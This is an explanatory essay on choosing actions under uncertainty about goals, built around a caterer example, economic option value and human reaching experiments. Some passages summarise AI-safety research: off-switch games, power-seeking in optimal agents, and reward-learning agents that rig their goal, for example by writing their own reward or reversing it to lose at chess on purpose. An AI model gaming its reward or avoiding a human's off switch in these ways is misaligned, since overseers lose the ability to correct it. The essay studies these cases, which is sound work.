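| Is it a dinner? | List A, 10 | List C, 5.4 | 7.7 |
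| Is it a reception? | List B, 6 | List A, 7.14 | 6.8 |

Asking about a dinner is best, and it raises her expected reward more than two-thirds of the way from 5.8 to 8.6. Asking about a reception helps much less than asking about a party, even though its answer is harder to predict and so carries more information in the technical sense (an entropy of 0.61 against 0.50). If waiting for an answer lowers her reward by 1, asking about a reception leaves her expected reward at 5.8, the same as shopping now.

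News can't lower her expected reward in these examples, because she picks the best list again after each answer. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) explain in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that a classic result by the statistician David Blackwell depends on the agent choosing this way. If one source of evidence is a noisier version of another, an agent that chooses optimally after seeing the evidence can never expect to do worse with the less noisy source. This isn't guaranteed for an agent that follows a fixed rule.

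For example, suppose the caterer tells an assistant to buy list B unless one event is more than 60% likely, in which case he should buy the best list for that event. Without any evidence, he buys list B and earns 5.8 on average. Suppose instead that he may hear the earlier remark that no children will be coming, which clients planning a dinner or a reception make half the time. If he hears it, a dinner is 62.5% likely, so he buys list A, worth 6.63, although list B would be worth 7.25. If he doesn't hear it, he buys list B, worth 4.83. His average falls to 0.4 × 6.63 + 0.6 × 4.83 = 5.55, whereas the caterer herself would have averaged 6.4 with the same evidence.

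The 60% threshold was reasonable as long as receptions and parties stayed in a 3 to 2 ratio, but the remark ruled out a party and left only receptions as the alternative. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more evidence can hurt under a fixed rule exactly when the rule's expected loss is not concave in the probabilities. When the agent always picks the best act, the expected loss is concave because it is the minimum of linear functions.

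### Evidence that arrives step by step

If the client will answer several questions, at a cost of 1 each, the caterer has to decide after every answer whether to ask another or go shopping. Her *belief state* is her current set of probabilities, and it contains everything she needs for this decision. Let V(b) be the most she can expect from belief b onwards. Then

V(b) = the larger of maxₐ Σ b(θ) R(a, θ) and −1 + Σₓ p(x | b) V(bₓ),

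where bₓ is her belief after answer x, and she chooses the question that makes the second expression largest.

She can solve this by working backwards. If she asks whether the event is a dinner and the answer is no, the probabilities become 0.6 for a reception and 0.4 for a party. Buying list C is then worth 5.4. Asking another question would settle the event and be worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 − 1 = 6.2, so she should ask it. Asking about a dinner first is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 7.1. Asking first about a party is worth 6.8, and about a reception 6.9, because she would need the second question more often.

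An agent may also have to move to collect evidence. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot searching a building for a victim. The robot knows the map and has a probability for each place the victim might be. It recognises the right place when it gets there, and tries to minimise the expected cost of reaching it.

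Suppose the victim is either in a room 2 metres to the left, with probability 0.4, or in a room 5 metres to the right, with probability 0.6. If the robot tries the left room first, it travels 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 metres on average. If it tries the right room first, it travels 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.8 metres. It should start with the less likely room because it is much closer. If a security monitor 1 metre down a side passage shows where the victim is, the robot should look there first. The detour adds 2 metres, and the robot then goes straight to the victim, for an average of 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8 metres.

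An agent that is uncertain about its goals can have a huge number of possible beliefs. If every step brings one of two noisy signals, there could be about a million histories after 20 steps, each with its own belief. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an observation either settles whether certain places are goals or gives no information. The robot in the corridor then has only three possible beliefs: its original one, certainty that the goal is the left room, and certainty that it is the right room. With finitely many beliefs, the robot can treat each combination of a position and a belief as one state and solve an ordinary shortest-path problem.

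They also claim a further shortcut for cases where the outcome of each move is certain, but it fails in the corridor. They link the start and the possible goals in a network, weight each link by its length times the probability that its endpoint is *not* the goal, and take the tree with the lowest total weight that reaches every possible goal. Here that tree has one branch from the start to each room, and its total weight is 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.2. The tree doesn't show which room the robot should try first. The total can't be the expected distance either, because even a robot that knew where the victim was would travel 3.8 metres on average. The reduction to a shortest-path problem does not depend on this claim.

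### Which options to keep open

Suppose the shops will let the caterer reserve some lists this morning, and she will choose among them after the client's call. Her first move is to choose a menu, meaning the set of lists she reserves. The value of a menu is the average, over events, of the reward from the best list on it for each event.

| Reserved lists | Dinner | Reception | Party | Expected reward |
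|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5.8 |
| A and B | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6.8 |
| A and C | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7.7 |
| B and C | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7.6 |
| C and D | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8.6 |

The best pair is lists A and C, even though list B is the best single list. List B is a compromise between events, and a caterer who can respond to the call needs a compromise less. Reserving the two lists with the highest individual scores would give A and B, which is worse by 0.9.

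Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from someone's preferences over menus and asking what can be inferred from them. If she already knew what she would want later, a menu would be only as good as its best item, so combining two menus could never produce a menu better than both. The caterer, however, prefers having both A and C to having either alone. Kreps showed that such preferences can still be rational. If they meet two conditions, the person ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and expected to choose the best item once she knew them. The first condition is that adding items never makes a menu worse. The second is that if some items add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing to any larger menu that contains it. The caterer meets both conditions. For example, list D adds nothing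 to a menu of B and C, and it also adds nothing to one of A, B and C.

Nehring (1999) extended this approach to moves whose resulting menu is uncertain, such as driving to a market stall that may be closed. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, made the set of possible future tastes essentially unique, which Kreps's theorem does not. They also allowed for someone who prefers a smaller menu because she expects to be tempted. The caterer has no such reason to prefer a smaller menu, since she will judge her later choice by the same rewards she uses now.

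Kreps's theorem does not recover a person's probabilities. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that representations of this kind cannot separate beliefs about future tastes from the tastes themselves. For example, the second caterer from the discussion of units, who thought the three events equally likely but cared more about dinners, would value every menu in the table as the original caterer does. Sadowski separates beliefs from tastes by also observing how a person's choice of menu changes with information. One could also record what the person later picks. If the original caterer reserves A, B and C for many clients, she will use list A half the time, while the second caterer will expect to use it only a third of the time.

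### Average optimal value

The same average appears in work on Markov decision processes, with states in place of menus. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the *average optimal value* of a state as the most reward an agent could expect from that state if it knew its reward function, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. This is the value of reaching the state for an agent that will learn its goal on arrival.

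They adjust this quantity to measure "power", by which they mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. They subtract the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control, and rescale the rest so that it stays bounded as the discount factor approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such draws averages 2/3. With n equally accessible places to settle, power is n/(n + 1), so each additional option adds less than the one before.

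Turner and colleagues also prove results that do not require independent rewards. Suppose turning left leads to one final state and turning right leads to a choice of two. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and the highest reward is on the right in four of them. More generally, if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, then whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right strictly better. At least as many rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour right as left.

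This is a count of rearranged reward functions, and an agent with a definite prior has no reason to treat them as equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution concentrated on a single state can give that state the greatest power, even if the agent can never leave it. Under the caterer's prior, reserving list B alone is better than reserving both C and D, so counting options is at best a rough substitute for averaging over the goals she considers possible.

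### Choices that cannot be undone

Environmental economists developed the idea of option value for decisions that destroy something irreplaceable. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain quantities as certain. Fisher (1997) restates their model with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In each period, a decision-maker chooses whether to develop a piece of land, and development is permanent. The future benefits are uncertain in the first period but become known at the start of the second.

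If the land is still undeveloped by then, the owner can choose whichever use has turned out better. Fisher defines option value as

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E denotes the expectation and the terms inside are second-period benefits. As with perfect information, Jensen's inequality implies that the difference is never negative. Planners leave it out when they replace the uncertain benefits with their averages. Fisher remarks that this may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have done it.

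The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the same idea, considers a forest that could become farmland. If the forest proves valuable, preserving it in both periods yields 320, compared with 140 for preserving it now and clearing it later. If it doesn't, the figures are 60 and 140. If the two cases are equally likely, committing now to permanent preservation yields (320 + 60)/2 = 190 on average. Waiting, and then clearing the forest only if it has proved less valuable, yields (320 + 140)/2 = 230. Clearing it immediately for a benefit of 210 would pass the usual test, which compares 210 with 190, but the owner would do better to wait.

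Economists define "option value" in different ways. By Fisher's definition, the option value here is 230 − 190 = 40, the amount that news adds if the owner preserves the forest for now. The OECD compares waiting with the best immediate commitment, which gives 230 − 210 = 20. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that Fisher's quantity differs from the value of information in the whole decision, although one bounds the other.

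In a separate literature on business investment, the value of being able to postpone a project is called its option value. Fisher proves that the two approaches are formally equivalent, because neither flexibility nor information is worth anything without the other. The same holds for the caterer. She can expect 5.8 if she can buy any list but gets no call, and also if the client will call but only list B is left. With both the call and the full choice of lists, she can expect 8.6.

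The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. But if developers can't judge the soil until they clear part of the forest, clearing a small area may be the best way to learn. Delay can also do irreversible damage. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting allows irreversible warming, although acting early may waste money that can't be recovered.

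There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value people placed on being able to learn before committing was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small and the payments were hypothetical, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

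In most of this work, the decision-maker knows what she wants but not what the land will provide. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) comes closer to the caterer's problem by making future preferences uncertain. The report finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful motive for conservation, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as lowering the discount rate on future benefits.

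### Correcting the first choice later

Many first moves are neither final nor free to change. Operations researchers use *stochastic programming with recourse* for such problems, where "recourse" means whatever the agent can do to correct its first choice after learning the unknown facts. The agent chooses x now and a correction y later, so it solves

maxₓ Σ p(θ) max_y [R(x, y, θ) − cost of y].

Suppose the caterer must buy a list this morning but can exchange it for any other after the call for a fee of 2. She will exchange it only if the improvement is greater than the fee.

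| First purchase | Dinner | Reception | Party | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 (exchange for B) | 7 (exchange for C) | 7.6 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 (exchange for C) | 7.2 |
| C | 8 (exchange for A) | 4 (exchange for B) | 9 | 7.0 |
| D | 8 (exchange for A) | 4 | 7 (exchange for C) | 6.6 |

She should now start with list A, which was worse than list B when she couldn't exchange it. List A did poorly at a reception or a party, but the exchange limits the damage at both. She pays the fee only half the time, so this plan is worth the same as waiting for the call, which always costs 1.

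A caterer who planned with the mean reward would buy list B. If she then responded sensibly to the call, she would earn 7.2, which is 0.4 less than the best plan. Operations researchers call this difference the *value of the stochastic solution*. It is what an agent gains by accounting for uncertainty in its first choice. The gain is much smaller than the 1.8 she lost through the same mistake when she had to choose between waiting and an irreversible purchase, because the first choice matters less when she can correct it with little loss.

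### Letting somebody else stop the act

An agent can also learn about its goal by proposing an act and seeing whether anyone objects. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure how good a particular act would be for her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and let her switch it off. They note that the robot cannot plan with the mean reward alone, because it can learn about its goal from the human's decision.

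Suppose the act is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and stops only harmful acts, proposing the act has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The gain of 3 over acting immediately is the value of the information in her decision. This value is never negative if she always decides correctly, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

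If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, proposing the act is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot does better to act without asking when e exceeds 0.3. A robot that is certain the act is good loses by asking if there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), drops the specific assumptions about the distributions of the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics of those two distributions.

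In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. Giving either of them more information cannot lower their expected payoff, but when the human is better informed, it can be optimal for the robot to defer to her less often. The robot therefore can't conclude that it should wait more just because the human has better information.

### When the agent can influence which goal it learns

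All these calculations assume that the first move affects what the agent learns about the goal, but not what the goal is. Whichever question the caterer asks, her probability for a party must average 0.2 over the possible answers. If she asks about a dinner, that probability becomes 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Her choice of question affects how much she learns, but it can't make a party seem more or less likely on average.

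If her first move m does influence the goal, p(θ | m) replaces p(θ) in the formula for the move's value. She can then raise her expected reward by choosing a move that makes an easy goal more likely, as she did earlier when her shopping swayed an undecided client. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* studies agents that do this while they are supposed to be learning their goal.

In the simplest example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so asking the mother gives the child no information. It also lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because her answer selects the reward function that values success more highly: asking her gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father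 gives 1.

The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what it might learn. It proves that every riggable process can produce this kind of certain loss, though sometimes only after a suitable relabelling of the rewards.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process to get an easier goal. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, the rewarded colour is equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To rule this out, the process must be *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about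 the world, outside the agent's control, determine the probabilities of the reward functions. The agent's observations are then ordinary evidence about those facts.

The paper tests these ideas in the small grid world described earlier, where an agent can ask a parent or go straight to the money or the stethoscope. The correct goal is whatever the mother would say.

- **Both parents would say "doctor".** The agent knows this, but its probabilities stay at 1/2 each until it actually asks. It avoids both parents and takes the money, for an apparent reward of 4.9. By the correct standard it gets −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.
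- **The parents' answers are independent.** The agent asks the father because he is closer, and expects 5.2. Since he often disagrees with the mother, its true average is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walks to the mother.

The first agent declines to wait because it can already predict that the answer would oblige it to pursue a harder goal, whereas the caterer would decline to wait for a call because the answer isn't worth the delay.

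The paper's remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned under some fixed policy. Suppose somebody tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one itself and put it in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, writing a new reward function doesn't change the goal. In the grid world, the fixed policy is to walk to the mother, and an agent that uses this definition avoids the failures above.

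This protection makes it harder to change the goal for good reasons. According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. The caterer could promise to serve whatever event the client would have named this morning, and would then gain nothing by swaying the client. But if the client has since decided, for her own reasons, to invite a dozen children, the promise would require the caterer to cook the wrong meal.

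## How people reach for a target they do not yet know

People often have to start a movement before they know its goal. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, give the example of a baseball batter. A pitch can arrive in 400 milliseconds, and the batter needs at least 200 milliseconds to react and 150 to swing, so he has to commit after seeing only the first 10–20% of the ball's flight.

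Researchers study this situation with a task called "go before you know". A participant moves a cursor by hand, and two possible targets appear, usually 20 cm away and equally far to the left and right. She must start reaching at a signal, and the screen shows which target is the real one only once her hand is moving. Most people start by aiming between the targets and then turn towards the correct one. This can be a sensible first move because they learn the correct target while they can still reach either side.

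### Two explanations with similar predictions

According to the *motor averaging* theory, the brain prepares a separate movement for each possible target and blends them, whether or not the blend is useful. According to the *performance optimisation* theory, it prepares a single movement, which it selects because that movement gives the best results. If a*(θ) is the best movement for target θ, averaging produces

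Σ p(θ) a*(θ),

while optimisation produces the movement with the highest expected reward.

The two theories often predict the same movement. If the cost of correcting a reach grows with the square of the angle between its initial direction and the target, the best initial direction is the average of the target directions, weighted by probability. With equally likely targets 30° to the left and right, both theories predict a straight-ahead start. If the right-hand target has a probability of 0.8, both predict a start 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18° to the right. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* (2021) confirms that people shift their initial direction with the probabilities, but this fits either theory.

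Other early findings were just as ambiguous. People rarely begin by reaching between the targets when they are far apart. An optimiser would avoid the middle because it is not close to either target, but averaging can also explain the finding if the brain blends similar plans more readily than dissimilar ones. In another experiment, people corrected their errors with medium strength when they did not know how wide the target would be. They may have averaged a strong and a weak response, or they may have planned a single response that saved effort and was usually accurate enough.

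### Changing the speed

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, tested the theories against each other by varying how fast people had to move. A slow reach leaves time to turn, so starting out between the targets should help. A fast reach leaves too little time, so it is better to guess a target and go straight for it. If the brain blends plans automatically, speed should not affect whether people start out between the targets.

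In the first experiment, 16 participants reached for targets 15° to 60° apart and saw the true target after moving 4 cm. Slow reaches took about 0.61 seconds and fast ones about 0.33. In the second experiment, 10 participants had less time to prepare because the targets appeared together with the signal to move. The table compares starting the reach toward a point between the targets with aiming directly at one of them.

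| Experiment and initial speed | Hits when starting in between | Hits when aiming at one target | Share of reaches that started in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.20–0.30 m/s | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| First, 0.40–0.50 m/s | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
| Second, 0.28–0.30 m/s | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second, 0.36–0.38 m/s | 27% | 40% | 31% |

People more often started by reaching between the possible targets at speeds where this worked better, as optimisation predicts. The pattern also held within each speed condition, so the instruction to move slowly or quickly cannot fully explain it. Having less time to prepare did not make these in-between reaches more common, although one would expect it to if they came from automatic blending.

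By the same figures, people fell short of the maximum success rate. At the slower speed in the second experiment, starting in between was twice as successful, but people did it only 57% of the time. Their average success rate was therefore about 43%, when always starting in between would have given them 55%. In the first experiment, they lost about 6 percentage points in the same way. These losses are rough estimates, because the success rates combine people of different skill, and three of the 16 participants in the first experiment never started in between.

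Alhussein and Smith accept that the experiment shows averaging is not compulsory, but they think the speed requirement may have led people to pick a target in advance. If so, we can learn little from the results about how the brain produces an intermediate movement.

### Preparing for the forces on the hand

Other experiments examine the intermediate movements. *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization* (Nashed, Diamond and colleagues, 2017) measured how tightly people gripped an object as they moved it. A robot pulled the object towards the midline with a force of 0.73 newtons for each centimetre it was off-centre. After 5 cm of a reach towards a target 30° to either side, the load was about 1.8 newtons, while on a straight-ahead reach it was close to zero. People learn such loads quickly and tighten their grip in advance.

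When both side targets appeared, averaging predicted a tight grip, because each of the two separate reaches needs one. Optimisation predicted a loose grip, which is all that a straight-ahead movement needs. The eight participants in the analysis started straight ahead with a loose grip, and its force did not differ significantly from that on reaches to a single central target. (Nashed and colleagues excluded a ninth participant, who tended to aim at one of the two targets.)

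They acknowledge that the averaging theory could still hold if people planned two curved movements that both began straight ahead, because the average of these would also need only a loose grip. They consider this unlikely, because people would have to plan a different movement to the same target depending on whether the other target was present. Another objection, from Alhussein and Smith, is that people set their grip mainly according to how much a load varies, whereas the predictions in this study used only the average load.

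In Alhussein and Smith's first experiment, a robot pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. It pushed one way on reaches to a left or right target and the other way on reaches to a central target. Sixteen participants learned to push back, cancelling roughly three-quarters of the force. The left and right targets then appeared together. Averaging predicted that participants would push the way they had learned to for both side targets, while optimisation predicted the opposite push, which suits a hand moving straight ahead.

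The force people applied before they knew the true target scored 0.77 on a scale from −1 (a perfect match with averaging) to +1 (a perfect match with optimisation). The score fell short of 1 partly because people did not always move exactly straight ahead. Alhussein and Smith used another ten participants to measure how the learned push varied with direction, and correcting for this raised the score to 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). They point out that this result rules out averaging of forces, but that the brain might still average the paths of the two movements and then work out the forces for the combined path.

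### Steering around an obstacle

Alhussein and Smith tested whether people average paths by adapting an earlier experiment that seemed to support averaging. An obstacle blocked the direct path to one target and extended so far outwards that people reaching for that target alone had to pass it on the inner side, near the midline. When both targets were possible, people started slightly away from the obstacle. They could have been averaging the detour with the direct reach to the other target, or they could have been planning to avoid a collision.

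Alhussein and Smith repeated this experiment with eight participants, and the results did not clearly favour either theory. For another 26 participants, they cut off the outer part of the obstacle so that people reaching for the blocked target alone went round the outside. Averaging therefore predicted that people facing two possible targets would start closer to the obstacle, while optimisation still predicted they would keep away from it. They started 2.7° away from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.06° when there was no obstacle. The mean squared error was 163.5 square degrees for the averaging model and 4.2 for the optimisation model. The averaging model still did much worse when Alhussein and Smith allowed unequal weights for the two plans.

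People whose movements varied more from one attempt to the next kept further from the obstacle. This makes sense because they were at greater risk of hitting it, but averaging does not predict this difference.

However, the optimisation model averaged two directions instead of calculating the chance of success for each possible direction. One was straight ahead, which is best for reaching either target in time, and the other would give a participant her usual clearance from the obstacle. For example, if she usually keeps 21° from the obstacle and a straight-ahead start gives her 15°, the model predicts that she will shift her direction by 3°, half of the missing 6°. The equal weighting of speed and safety is an assumption. The experiment is good evidence that people take both into account, but it does not show that they found the direction with the highest expected reward.

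### Two targets or two cursors

In *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity*, Onagawa, Mukai and Kudo (2022) placed both possible targets in the same direction but at different distances, between 10 and 22 cm away. People start faster when a target is further away, so averaging predicts an initial speed halfway between the speeds for the two distances. An optimiser might start more slowly than that, because speeding up for the far target takes less effort than braking hard for the near one. The 22 participants started more slowly than averaging predicts, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the three combinations of distances.

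Another condition had one target and two possible cursors, one of which disappeared once the hand was moving. The hand had to cover the same range of distances as before, so speeding up and braking should have taken the same effort. But this time the initial speed did not differ significantly from the average. Someone who maximised the same reward with equally good information would have started at the same speed in both conditions.

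The information may not have been equally good. People usually look at the target when they reach, so they may have seen the two cursors less clearly and planned from a point between them. Onagawa and colleagues did not record eye movements, so they could not check this. They also did not measure the cost of braking, which the optimisation account of the slower start depends on, and they reject neither theory completely. Half the participants had 500 milliseconds to reach the target and half had 750, but this made no detectable difference.

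### The current case for averaging

Averaging still has defenders, who now propose a more flexible version. In Zhong, Pouratian and colleagues (2026), *An integrative computational approach for obstacle avoidance during action selection*, the hand follows a weighted mixture of policies,

π(x) = Σ vⱼ(x) πⱼ(x),

where x is the current state of the hand, πⱼ is the policy for approaching target j or avoiding obstacle j, and vⱼ is its weight. The weights depend on effort and the risk of a collision, and they change during the movement. In simulations, the hand curves around obstacles and sometimes moves towards one before avoiding it, as people also do. Zhong and colleagues compared these paths with human behaviour only qualitatively, and they say that they have not yet shown that their model fits human data better than its rivals do.

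The earlier experiments are weaker evidence against this version. They rule out a simple average of the movements that people make to each target alone, but a policy also covers states in which the hand is already moving straight ahead. The policies for the left and right targets could both include the loose grip, or the sideways push, that suits such a state. A separate avoidance policy could steer the hand away from the shortened obstacle. If the weights can depend on everything that affects success, it may be hard to distinguish such a mixture from a single optimised plan by watching people move.

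In early brain recordings, neurons associated with both targets seemed to be active while monkeys waited to move. Alhussein and Smith note that the researchers recorded only a few neurons at a time and combined many trials, so the monkeys could have planned for one target on some trials and for the other on the rest. A later study recorded 100 to 160 neurons at once in one motor area and found a plan for a single target on each trial. Wong and Haith add that activity related to two targets may represent two goals, which the brain could hold while preparing only one plan.

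### Which reward people maximise

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success and the participants practised. Participants in Alhussein and Smith's force experiment made 1,305 reaches. Alhussein and Smith also adjusted the time limit to each person's recent speed, because in pilot tests some people who were often too slow stopped beginning their reaches between the possible targets. The results therefore show that people can learn which movements succeed when they get feedback after every attempt. They could learn this by trial and error, without estimating any probabilities, and the results do not show how well they would do on a single unfamiliar attempt.

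Most of the experiments also rewarded only a hit or a miss. The expected reward is then proportional to the probability of a hit, so people who dislike risk and people who don't should choose the same movement. The results do provide some evidence about worst-case reasoning. At the faster speed in Wong and Haith's first experiment, aiming at one target succeeded 44.7% of the time. If a wrong guess always missed, this means about 89% success when the guess was right and none when it was wrong. Starting in between succeeded 34.9% of the time, presumably about equally for either target. Someone who wanted the best worst case from a fixed movement would have started in between, but people did so in only 15.7% of these reaches. (Choosing a side by tossing a coin would give a 44.7% chance of success for either target, so worst-case reasoning that allows random choices could also explain why people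 aimed at one target.)

In *Deciding While Acting*, Ulbrich and Gail (2023) varied both the probability of each target and the number of tokens it was worth. On two-thirds of trials, a signal during the movement showed the 20 participants which target to reach. On the rest, they could choose freely but earned nothing. Before they could react to the signal, people leaned towards targets that were more probable or worth more. A given percentage change in probability had almost twice the effect of the same percentage change in tokens.

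People's preferences did not follow the expected number of tokens. A target with a 75% chance of being the right one and a reward of 2.5 tokens has the same expected value as one with a 25% chance and 7.5 tokens, but people preferred the more probable target. They showed no clear preference between a 75% chance of 1 token and a 25% chance of 9, although the second has three times the expected value. Ulbrich and Gail conclude that probability matters more than reward when people adjust a movement already under way, perhaps because they can prepare better for a likely movement.

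It is also possible that people maximised a reward that depended on time as well as tokens, because they had to repeat every failed trial later. If repeating a trial was as bad as losing 3 tokens, whichever target they missed, the stakes in the second comparison are 0.75 × (1 + 3) = 3 and 0.25 × (9 + 3) = 3, which would explain why people showed no clear preference. In the first comparison, the stakes are 4.1 for the more probable target and 2.6 for the other, which would explain why people leaned towards the more probable one. The assumption is plausible because 3 tokens were worth only about 0.6 cents and a trial took about 6 seconds.

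But the figure of 3 tokens was chosen to fit the behaviour, and almost any lean could be explained this way with enough freedom to adjust the reward. Karni and Schmeidler showed that, for choices in general, behaviour alone is not enough to separate probabilities from values. If the experiment were repeated without making people redo failed trials, they would lose much less time by failing, and the results would show whether they still gave probability more weight than tokens.

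## Why average over goals at all

The definition of Bayes risk gives the caterer no reason to average over events. She could instead prepare for the worst case, or only for the most likely event. There are four main arguments for averaging, and each rests on premises she might reject.

### Ruling out list D

No single list beats list D at every event, but tossing a fair coin between lists B and C does.

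| Choice | Dinner | Reception | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| List B | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| List C | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Fair coin between B and C | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| List D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One choice *dominates* another if its risk is no higher under any goal and lower under at least one. A choice is *admissible* if no other choice dominates it, so list D is inadmissible. The coin doesn't have to be fair; any probability of list B between 1/3 and 5/9 would work.

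List D is therefore not the best choice under any prior. The coin toss has an expected reward above 4 whatever the prior is. That reward is the average of the expected rewards of lists B and C, so at least one of those lists must also have an expected reward above 4.

Wald's more surprising results go in the other direction, from admissibility to priors. If there are finitely many goals and the losses are finite, every admissible decision rule minimises Bayes risk for some prior, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains. The proof is geometric. Each list is a point whose three coordinates are its rewards at the three events, and random choices between lists fill in the space between these points to form a solid. If a choice is admissible, no point of the solid is better in every coordinate, so a flat plane can pass through the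 choice with the solid on one side and all the better points on the other. The plane corresponds to a weighted sum of the coordinates with no negative weights. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which the choice is best.

Conversely, a rule that minimises Bayes risk is admissible if the prior gives every goal a positive probability. If the prior gives some goal zero probability, the rule may be inadmissible. For example, if the caterer were certain of a dinner, a list worth 10 at a dinner and 0 otherwise would tie for best, even though list A dominates it.

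The same reasoning applies to how she uses evidence. Lists B and C are both admissible purchases, but the rule "C after the remark that no children will be coming, otherwise B" is inadmissible. It earns 6.5 at a dinner, 4.5 at a reception and 0 at a party. The opposite rule, "B after the remark, otherwise C", earns the same at a dinner and a reception but 9 at a party.

The connection is weaker with infinitely many possible goals. In *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) point out that Wald needed strong compactness and continuity assumptions, and that without them some admissible rules are not optimal for any ordinary prior. They restore the connection by allowing priors that give some goals an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. With infinitely many acts, there may be no admissible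 choice. In an example from Duanmu and Roy, the agent can pick any loss above 0 and up to 1, so whatever loss it picks, half that loss would be better.

The main weakness of the argument is that it doesn't determine which prior to use. Lists A, B and C are all admissible, so the argument doesn't rule out buying list A even when the caterer thinks a party is almost certain.

The argument rules out more if she applies it to several choices at once. Suppose she switches from list B to list C, which loses 3 at a dinner or a reception and gains 9 at a party. Suppose she also accepts a side deal that gains 2 at a dinner or a reception and loses 10 at a party. The switch is reasonable if the probability of a party is at least 1/4, and the deal is reasonable if that probability is at most 1/6. Each is admissible by itself, but together they leave her worse off by 1 at every event than if she had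 kept list B and refused the deal. She must use the same prior for both choices to be sure of avoiding such combinations, although any prior will do.

The argument also relies on some averaging from the start. At a party, the coin toss yields either 0 or 9, which beats a certain 4 only for someone who already values a gamble with known chances at its average. Wald's theorem therefore extends averaging from coin tosses to unknown goals, and someone who doesn't accept averaging for coin tosses has no reason to accept the conclusion.

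### Averages over many clients

Suppose the caterer serves many clients whose events are independent draws with her probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. By the law of large numbers, if there are enough clients, buying list B every time will very probably earn close to 5.8 per client, and buying list C every time close to 5.2. List B earns more in total if fewer than a quarter of the events are parties.

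| Number of clients | Probability that list B earns more than list C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

List B has an 80% chance of doing better for a single client because it does better whenever the event is not a party. That chance has little to do with average reward. If the probability of a party were 0.3, list C would have the higher expected reward, but list B would still do better for 70% of clients.

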